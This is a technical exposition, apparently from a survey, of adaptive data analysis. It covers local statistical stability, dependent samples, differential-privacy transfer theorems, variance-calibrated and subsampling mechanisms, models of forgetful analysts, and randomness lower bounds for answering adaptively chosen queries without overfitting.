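Suppose each record is a fair bit and the mechanism reports the sample's parity, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. This reveals nothing about any single record, because the others are equally likely to make the total odd or even. The stability loss is therefore 0, and local max-information holds too. Knowing the parity also doesn't help an analyst choose an average over single records that overfits the sample. But the answer rules out half of all possible samples. An odd sample never occurs with the answer "even", whereas a fresh sample is odd while the answer is "even" about a quarter of the time. This violates max-information with ε = 1 and δ = 1/5.

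Suppose the mechanism publishes one record chosen at random from the sample, and no value has a probability above 1/n² in the population. A random record from the sample matches the published one with probability at least 1/n, but a fresh draw from the population matches it with probability at most 1/n². For n above 6, the mechanism therefore violates local max-information with ε = 1 and δ = 1/(2n), even though its stability loss is at most 1/n.

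### The difficulty of combining mechanisms

LSS composes adaptively, but under a demanding condition. Each answer changes the distribution of possible samples to a posterior, and the next mechanism must be stable under that posterior. If each of k mechanisms is (ε, δ)-LSS under every posterior that earlier answers could create, the whole sequence is (kε, kδ)-LSS. If the average loss is also at most a in each round, the total loss is at most √(8k ln(1/δ′))·ε + ka, except with probability δ′ + kδ/ε. This bound grows more slowly than kε when a is much smaller than ε.

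A simple example shows why stability under the original population is not enough. Let the records be n independent random strings of 100 bits.

- One mechanism publishes the bitwise difference between each record and the next. Every record is still equally likely to be any string, so the loss is 0.
- Another mechanism publishes the first record, with a loss of at most 1/n.
- Together they reveal the whole sample, since anyone can start from the first record and apply the differences one by one. The loss is then almost 1.

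Once the differences are public, the records are no longer independent, and one of them determines all the rest. Applying the composition theorem would require ruling out such effects for every possible history of answers.

Differential privacy avoids this problem because its definition compares datasets directly, without reference to a population. One can therefore compose the private mechanisms first and then derive LSS for the whole interaction from the original, independent sample. But this works only for mechanisms that are already private, so it gives no new way to answer queries with less noise.

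LSS explains what makes an answer dangerous, but it has not helped anyone build a better mechanism. Shenfeld and Ligett (2021) later acknowledged this in *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, writing that LSS lacks natural composition guarantees and "has thus yielded no new algorithmic insights". Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022), in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, likewise remarked that it had not yet led to new algorithms. In the 2023 version of their paper, Shenfeld and Ligett describe LSS as necessary and sufficient "under several assumptions" and use a covariance formula to give another proof that it is sufficient.

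### When the records depend on each other

The definition of LSS and both theorems also apply to samples whose records are dependent, such as successive measurements of one process. The population value of a query is then its expected average on a fresh sample. But differential privacy no longer guarantees LSS, and without further assumptions it can be impossible to answer queries accurately. Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, give an example with two populations. In both, all records are ½ with probability one half. Otherwise, all are 0 in the first population and 1 in the second. Anyone who sees a sample full of ½s cannot tell whether the true mean is 1/4 or 3/4, even if the question was fixed in advance.

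One solution is to limit the dependence between records, which Kontorovich and colleagues measure with *Gibbs dependence*, ψ. For each record, they take the statistical distance between its distribution before and after all the other records are known. They average these distances over the n records, and ψ is the largest such average over all possible values of the records. Independent records have ψ = 0. For large enough n, an (ε, δ)-private mechanism with (α, β)-sample accuracy is (α + 10ε + 2ψ, β + δ/ε)-distribution accurate, so dependence adds at most 2ψ to the error, however many queries there are. Treating the records as independent would require ψ to be well below 1/n.

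An error of order ψ is unavoidable for private mechanisms in general. Suppose x\* is a secret random number between 0 and 1, and each record equals x\* with probability ψ and is otherwise a new random number. In a large sample, x\* appears about ψn times, so a private algorithm can find and publish it without depending much on any one record. The query that checks whether a record equals x\* then averages about ψ on the sample, but its population value is 0 because a fresh sample would have a different secret number. Differential privacy does not capture this risk, but LSS does, because publishing x\* has a stability loss of about ψ.

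For Markov chains, in which each record depends directly only on its neighbors, Kontorovich and colleagues showed that keeping every t-th record reduces the dependence from ψ to at most ψ^t. If ψ is 0.5, keeping every fifth record reduces it to at most about 0.03, but requires five times as much data.

The other solution is to restrict the queries. Bassily and Freund allowed any dependence between records but required *concentrated queries*, whose average on a fresh sample is within τ of the population value except with probability γ. Exact averages are then accurate enough for queries fixed in advance. For adaptive queries, they used typical stability to prove that a mechanism that adds noise can answer about 1/τ² queries if γ is small enough. When τ is 1/√n, the usual sampling error, this is about n queries, compared with about n² for independent records. Kontorovich and colleagues reached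 about n queries more simply, by limiting the precision of the answers and applying the union bound for short outputs. Their method requires γ to be exponentially small in the number of queries, but the mechanism does not need to know in advance how concentrated the queries are.

Rapoport and colleagues proved that mechanisms limited to adding noise to sample averages cannot do much better. In their construction, the possible records form 1/τ groups, and one secret index determines which record from each group is in the sample. Each chosen record appears τn times.

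1. The analyst draws a random p between 0 and 1 and asks a query that is 1 with probability p on each record in the first group, and 0 in all other groups. Its average on any sample is either 0 or τ, so it is always concentrated.
2. Each possible index gets a score, which rises when the answer is higher than expected and the query was 1 on that index's record. The true index gains τ/6 per query on average, and the others gain nothing.
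3. After about 1/τ² queries, up to a logarithmic factor, the true index has the highest score. More noise does not prevent this, because useful answers must stay within a bounded range.
4. The last query is 1 on the records in the sample and 0 elsewhere. It is concentrated because a fresh sample would almost certainly have a different index, but its sample average is 1 and its population value is close to 0.

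When γ follows Hoeffding's inequality, this limits noise addition to about n queries. Rapoport and colleagues also gave a simpler proof that adding noise can handle nearly this many. They compare the real mechanism with an imaginary one that adds the same noise to the population values. The imaginary mechanism reveals nothing about the sample, so its queries stay concentrated. The two mechanisms' answers have similar distributions as long as the sample and population values are within τ of each other. The composition theorem of differential privacy then implies that the full transcripts stay similar for about 1/τ² queries, up to logarithmic factors.

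These limits are consistent with the n² queries possible under weak Gibbs dependence, because in the construction one record determines all the others and ψ is close to 1. The limits apply only to mechanisms that add independent noise from a fixed distribution, so a different kind of mechanism might answer more than about n concentrated queries.

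## How does differential privacy prevent overfitting, and when is less noise enough?

LSS shows which answers are dangerous, but practical mechanisms still get their guarantees mostly from differential privacy. In 2019 Jung, Ligett, Shenfeld and colleagues found a new proof of the transfer theorem, which guarantees that a mechanism that is differentially private and accurate on the sample is also accurate on the distribution. Their proof uses one imagined step instead of the monitor argument's many imagined runs, and its constants are much smaller.

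### Redrawing the dataset

Suppose an interaction on a sample S has produced a transcript r, the full list of queries and answers. We then draw a new dataset S′ from the posterior, which is the distribution of datasets given r. The pair (S′, r) has the same distribution as (S, r), so the answers must be as accurate on S′ as they were on S. But the mechanism gave those answers before S′ was drawn, so its answer to a query q can only be accurate if it is close to the posterior mean, which is the average of q(S′) over all the datasets that might be drawn.

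The error of an answer can be split into two parts: the distance from the answer to the posterior mean, which is the expected value on the sample given that answer, and the distance from the posterior mean to the true value. Suppose a mechanism adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.05 to the share of heads in 100 fair coin flips and answers 0.58. The sampling error also has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so on average half of the deviation from 0.5 comes from the noise and half from the sample. The posterior mean is therefore about 0.54, which is 0.04 away from both the answer and the true value of 0.5.

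Sample accuracy limits the distance from the answer to the posterior mean:

1. Suppose an answer a exceeds the posterior mean of its query by more than α + c. Then a exceeds q(S′) by more than α + c on average.
2. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, so the part of the error beyond α is never more than 1. It can only average more than c if S′ violates sample accuracy with probability above c.
3. Violations have a total probability of at most β, so transcripts with such an answer have a probability of at most β/c. The same argument covers answers that are too low.

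Privacy limits the distance from the posterior mean to the population value:

1. If we learn that a random record of the sample is x, the probability of any set of transcripts rises to at most e^ε times its previous value, plus δ.
2. Let R be the set of transcripts in which some query's posterior mean exceeds its population value by more than (e^ε − 1) + 2d. By Bayes' rule and step 1, these excesses, weighted by the probability of each transcript, add up to at most (e^ε − 1)·Pr[R] + δ.
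3. They also add up to more than ((e^ε − 1) + 2d)·Pr[R], so Pr[R] is below δ/2d. Posterior means that are too low contribute at most the same again, for a total of δ/d.

Jung and colleagues called this second property *posterior sensitivity*, and Shenfeld and Ligett later renamed it *Bayes stability*. The property also holds for any query the analyst derives from the transcript but never submits.

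Adding the two parts gives the theorem. If a mechanism is (ε, δ)-private and (α, β)-sample accurate, then for any c, d > 0, every answer is within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population value, except with probability β/c + δ/d. For example, take ε = 0.05, α = 0.03, β = δ = 0.00001 and c = d = 0.001. The error is at most 0.03 + 0.0513 + 0.003 ≈ 0.084, with a failure probability of 0.02.

Dividing by c and d means that β and δ must be about a thousand times smaller than the failure probability we want, but this increases the error only slightly because normal noise has thin tails. With 1,000 queries, reducing β from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ increases α by only about 7%. For δ = 0, Jung and colleagues also give a simpler proof that avoids the division. The error is then at most α + (e^ε − 1) + √(2 ln(2/η)/n), except with probability β + η, for any η > 0. With 100,000 records and η = 0.01, the last term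 is about 0.01. They could extend this argument to δ > 0 only with an extra factor of n in δ, which made the result worse than the main theorem.

The main proof also works for queries that are not averages, as long as changing one record changes the result by at most Δ. The privacy part of the error is then multiplied by nΔ, which equals 1 for linear queries. This extension covers requests to fit a model by minimizing a loss.

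### Better constants at the same rate

The original transfer theorem of Dwork and colleagues did not reach the best possible rate. Bassily and colleagues reached it, with a sample size of order √k/α². Jung and colleagues' new proof keeps that rate and reduces the dataset size at which private noise starts to beat data splitting. They compared the methods when all answers must be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% probability. Their bound overtakes splitting at a far smaller dataset than either earlier bound, even after other researchers had optimized the constants of the Bassily bound numerically. At reasonable dataset sizes, this gain is larger than the gain from the Dwork bound to the Bassily bound.

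Under their formula for normal noise, answering 1,000 queries requires about 270,000 records and noise with a standard deviation of about 0.009, while splitting the data requires 530,000 records. At roughly 300 queries, both methods need about 150,000 records. So private noise became useful for large datasets, but at that accuracy this theorem still doesn't help a study with a few thousand participants.

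### Overfitting as a covariance

The rest of the unnecessary noise comes from the privacy requirement itself. A private mechanism must hide every possible record under every possible query, so its noise must scale with the query's range Δ, the largest difference between the query's values on two records. But if a query measures how common a trait is and 1% of people have it, replacing one random person with another usually doesn't change the answer.

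In the published 2023 version of *Generalization in the Face of Adaptivity*, Shenfeld and Ligett start from an exact formula for how much a query overfits. Let r again be everything the analyst has seen, and define the *Bayes factor* of a record x as

K(x) = P(x | r) / P(x).

It is above 1 if the answers made x more likely to be in the sample and below 1 if they made x less likely. Its average over the population is 1. The posterior mean of a query q is Σ P(x | r)q(x), which is the population average of K(x)q(x). Subtracting the population value therefore gives

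E[K·q] − E[q] = E[K·q] − E[K]·E[q] = Cov(q, K).

The amount by which a query overfits is exactly its covariance with K, which represents what the earlier answers revealed. If a mechanism reports 60 heads in 100 fair flips, K is 1.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, and the query "is it heads?" has a covariance of 0.1 with K. If each record also contains the weekday of the flip, a query about weekdays has a covariance of 0 with K, because the answer revealed nothing about weekdays.

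The worst query with range Δ overfits by Δ times the stability loss, which is why LSS limits overfitting. The covariance of q and K is also at most the product of their standard deviations, so a query with low variance cannot overfit much unless K varies a great deal. Differential privacy with δ = 0 keeps K between e^(−ε) and e^ε for every record, but keeping K close to 1 for typical records is enough for valid statistics.

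### A stability notion that depends on the queries

To use this, Shenfeld and Ligett needed a condition that composes, which LSS had lacked. They call it *pairwise concentration*. (Their 2021 preprint used a different stability notion.) For two datasets s and s′ and an answer r, let L(r) = ln(Pr[r | s] / Pr[r | s′]), which measures how strongly the answer points to s over s′. A mechanism is φ-pairwise concentrated if, for all s, s′, q and every t ≥ 0,

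E[exp((t − 1)·L(r))] ≤ exp(t(t − 1)·φ(s, s′; q)),

where r is the mechanism's random answer on s. Differential privacy has fixed numbers ε and δ in place of the function φ. Here the bound can be small for pairs of datasets that the query barely distinguishes.

For normal noise with standard deviation η, φ is (q(s) − q(s′))²/(2η²). If s and s′ are identical except that one contains x where the other contains y, this equals (q(x) − q(y))²/(2n²η²). For the 1% trait, two random people have the same value 98% of the time, which makes φ 0. The average of (q(x) − q(y))² is therefore about 0.02, but a privacy analysis has to use the maximum, 1.

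Under composition, the values of φ for the k queries actually asked add up. The analyst chooses these queries in response to random answers, so the sum is itself random. The definition for a whole interaction therefore moves φ inside the expectation and requires E[exp((t − 1)(L − tφ))] ≤ 1.

A rough calculation shows how much noise this calls for. Let σ be the standard deviation of each query in the population.

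1. For two random people, (q(x) − q(y))² averages 2σ². After k queries, the sum of φ is therefore about kσ²/(n²η²).
2. The Bayes factor then typically differs from 1 by about the square root of this, √k·σ/(nη). By the covariance formula, the next query overfits by at most about √k·σ²/(nη).
3. The noise adds an error of about η to each answer. The two errors are equal when η = σ√(√k/n), which is the noise level that Shenfeld and Ligett use.
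4. Setting η equal to the desired error α gives n ≈ σ²√k/α².

The actual proof must also deal with unusual records and unlucky answers. The theorem is that normal noise gives (α, β)-distribution accuracy with a sample size of order

max(Δ/α, σ²/α²)·√k,

up to logarithmic factors. The privacy analysis of the same mechanism gives (Δ²/α²)·√k. The term Δ/α is unavoidable because even a single query fixed in advance needs that many records to rule out rare, extreme values. The improvement resembles the step from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range, to Bernstein's, which also uses the variance.

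For the trait with 1% prevalence and α = 0.005, the range is 1 and the variance is 0.0099, so the factor before √k falls from 40,000 to about 400. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 such queries need 40,000 records instead of 4 million. With noise scaled to the range, 40,000 records would leave an error of about 0.05, five times the prevalence. For a trait that half of the population has, the factor only falls from 40,000 to 10,000. For traits rarer than about 0.5%, Δ/α is the larger term and the factor stays at 200.

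The second theorem covers queries with no finite range, if they are *sub-Gaussian*, which means that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Height, for example, is roughly sub-Gaussian. The sample size is again of order σ²√k/α². A privacy analysis of plain noise gives no guarantee here, because one extreme record could move the average by any amount. The earlier proof also fails, because step 2 of its first half relies on no error exceeding 1. Shenfeld and Ligett use the whole tail of the noise distribution instead.

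Both theorems assume independent records and linear queries, and the mechanism must know a bound on each query's variance. The bounds can differ between queries, and the mechanism scales the noise to each one. If a bound is four times too high, that query's error doubles, and the other queries' errors can only shrink. If a bound is too low, that query's answer has less noise and is more accurate, but it reveals more about the sample and increases the error of every later query. The increase for each later query is smaller if there are many of them.

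### Other ways to exploit low variance

Queries with low variance are common. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) gives the example of the difference between two predictors for the same problem, which is 0 wherever they agree. Feldman and Steinke had already developed a method whose error scales with the query's standard deviation. It splits the data into blocks, averages the query on each block and privately selects an approximate median of these averages. Its guarantee holds with high probability, but the method is more complicated than adding noise.

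Their second method adds normal noise scaled to the query's standard deviation on the sample, so nobody has to know the variance in advance. A small minimum amount of noise covers queries that have no variance on the sample. The analysis compares the output on the full data with the output after removing one record, and averages the difference over all records. A mechanism could expose one person completely and still pass this test, which would be unacceptable for privacy but does little harm to generalization.

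The drawback is that the guarantee bounds only the expected error. Let τ = √(√(2k ln(2k))/n). The largest error, measured in units of max(τσ, τ²), is at most 4 on average. By Markov's inequality, it is at most 40 with probability at least 90%, and at most 400 with probability at least 99%. The bound in Shenfeld and Ligett's theorem depends only logarithmically on the failure probability β, but the theorem requires a known bound on the variance.

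*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) avoids both drawbacks with a mechanism that adds no noise to the average. To answer a yes-or-no query, it picks records at random from the sample and reports the share for which the answer is yes. For other queries with values between 0 and 1, each chosen record x counts as a yes with probability q(x). With high probability, every answer is within max(τσ, τ²) of the query's population value p, where σ² is now p(1 − p). The sample size is of order √k/τ², up to logarithmic factors. For the 1% trait this is again about 400√k, and each answer uses only about n/√k of the records.

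Blanc's underlying theorem also applies when there is no mechanism. If each of k analyses uses w random records and has one of m possible results, a sample of order w√(km) keeps the results representative. If an analyst runs 10,000 analyses, each using ten records to choose among five options, this takes about 2,200 records, ignoring constants, while fresh data for every analysis would take 100,000. Analysts can follow this rule without designing noise, although few real studies use so little of their data at a time.

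### Analysts who forget

All these guarantees hold against an analyst who remembers every answer and uses them in the most damaging way. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) model a more ordinary analyst, who updates an internal state after each answer and chooses the next query from that state alone.

A *progressive* analyst gradually forgets earlier answers. If two analysts start in different states and then see the same answer, the distance between their states shrinks by at least a factor λ < 1. Zrnic and Hardt also assume that states have limited precision, as they do in a computer. After enough rounds, an old answer changes the state by less than the smallest possible step, so an analyst who saw only the most recent answers would behave almost identically. The sample size for k one-dimensional queries is of order K·log(k)/α², ignoring further logarithmic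 factors, where K = log(1/(1 − λ))/log(1/λ). K is 1 for λ = 0.5, about 22 for λ = 0.9 and about 460 for λ = 0.99. For fixed λ, adaptivity therefore increases the required sample size by only a constant factor.

A *conservative* analyst instead gives each new answer less weight than the one before, like someone anchored to a first impression. If the weights decline at a fixed rate, the required sample size again grows only logarithmically with k. Gradient descent fits these models in various settings, which may help explain why it overfits less than its adaptivity would suggest. The majority-vote attacker fits neither model, because it has to keep every sign, with equal weight, until the last question.

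It is hard to check whether a human analyst qualifies, and anyone who keeps notes may not. Shenfeld and Ligett suggest a way to connect the two approaches. Their covariance is small if the answers reveal little, but also if the next query depends little on what the answers revealed. For an analyst who forgets, one could condition the posterior on the analyst's current state instead of the full transcript. They leave this to future work.

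### Less randomness, or a known population

Cohen and colleagues showed in a 2026 paper that deterministic mechanisms fail after roughly n queries. They also showed that a mechanism with b random bits fails after about n + b queries against an analyst with unlimited computing power. Answering n² queries therefore requires on the order of n² random bits, and that many are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

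Their attack is easiest to understand for mechanisms that use only a query's values on the sample. The analyst lists every dataset consistent with the answers so far and simulates the mechanism on each. For each j, a candidate query tests whether a record is among the first j possible values. The answer must be near 0 when j is 0 and near 1 when j includes every value, and raising j by one changes the answer only for datasets that contain the added value. At some j, the simulated answers differ enough that any real answer rules out at least a tenth of the remaining datasets. Values that most of these datasets share need separate treatment. After about n log n rounds, only the true sample is left. Cohen and colleagues used ChatGPT to find the proof for all deterministic mechanisms.

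The simulation is far too slow for a real analyst to run. If the analyst has limited computing power, a deterministic mechanism can extract a few random bits from the sample, stretch them with a pseudorandom generator, and again answer about n² queries. This assumes that pseudorandom generators exist.

*Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) goes below √k by assuming the population is partly known. The mechanism and the analyst can both sample from a reference distribution, and no record is more than B times as likely in the population as in the reference. This assumption fits experiments in which researchers know how the inputs arise but not the outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes, pairing each input with a random label gives B = 2.

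The mechanism maintains a rough model of the data, built from the reference distribution and a few past queries. If the model's estimate is close to the sample average, the mechanism returns that estimate. Otherwise it returns the rounded sample average and corrects the model. It makes at most on the order of B/α² corrections, however many queries arrive. Every query the analyst asked can be reconstructed from this short list of corrections, so the proof can use a union bound over all possible lists. The mechanism runs in polynomial time, needs about B·log(k/α)/α⁴ + log(1/β)/α² records, and does not use differential privacy.

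The data this method needs grows only logarithmically with k, but it scales with 1/α⁴ instead of 1/α². With B = 2 and α = 0.1, and ignoring constants, this method needs less data than private noise only beyond about 14 million queries.
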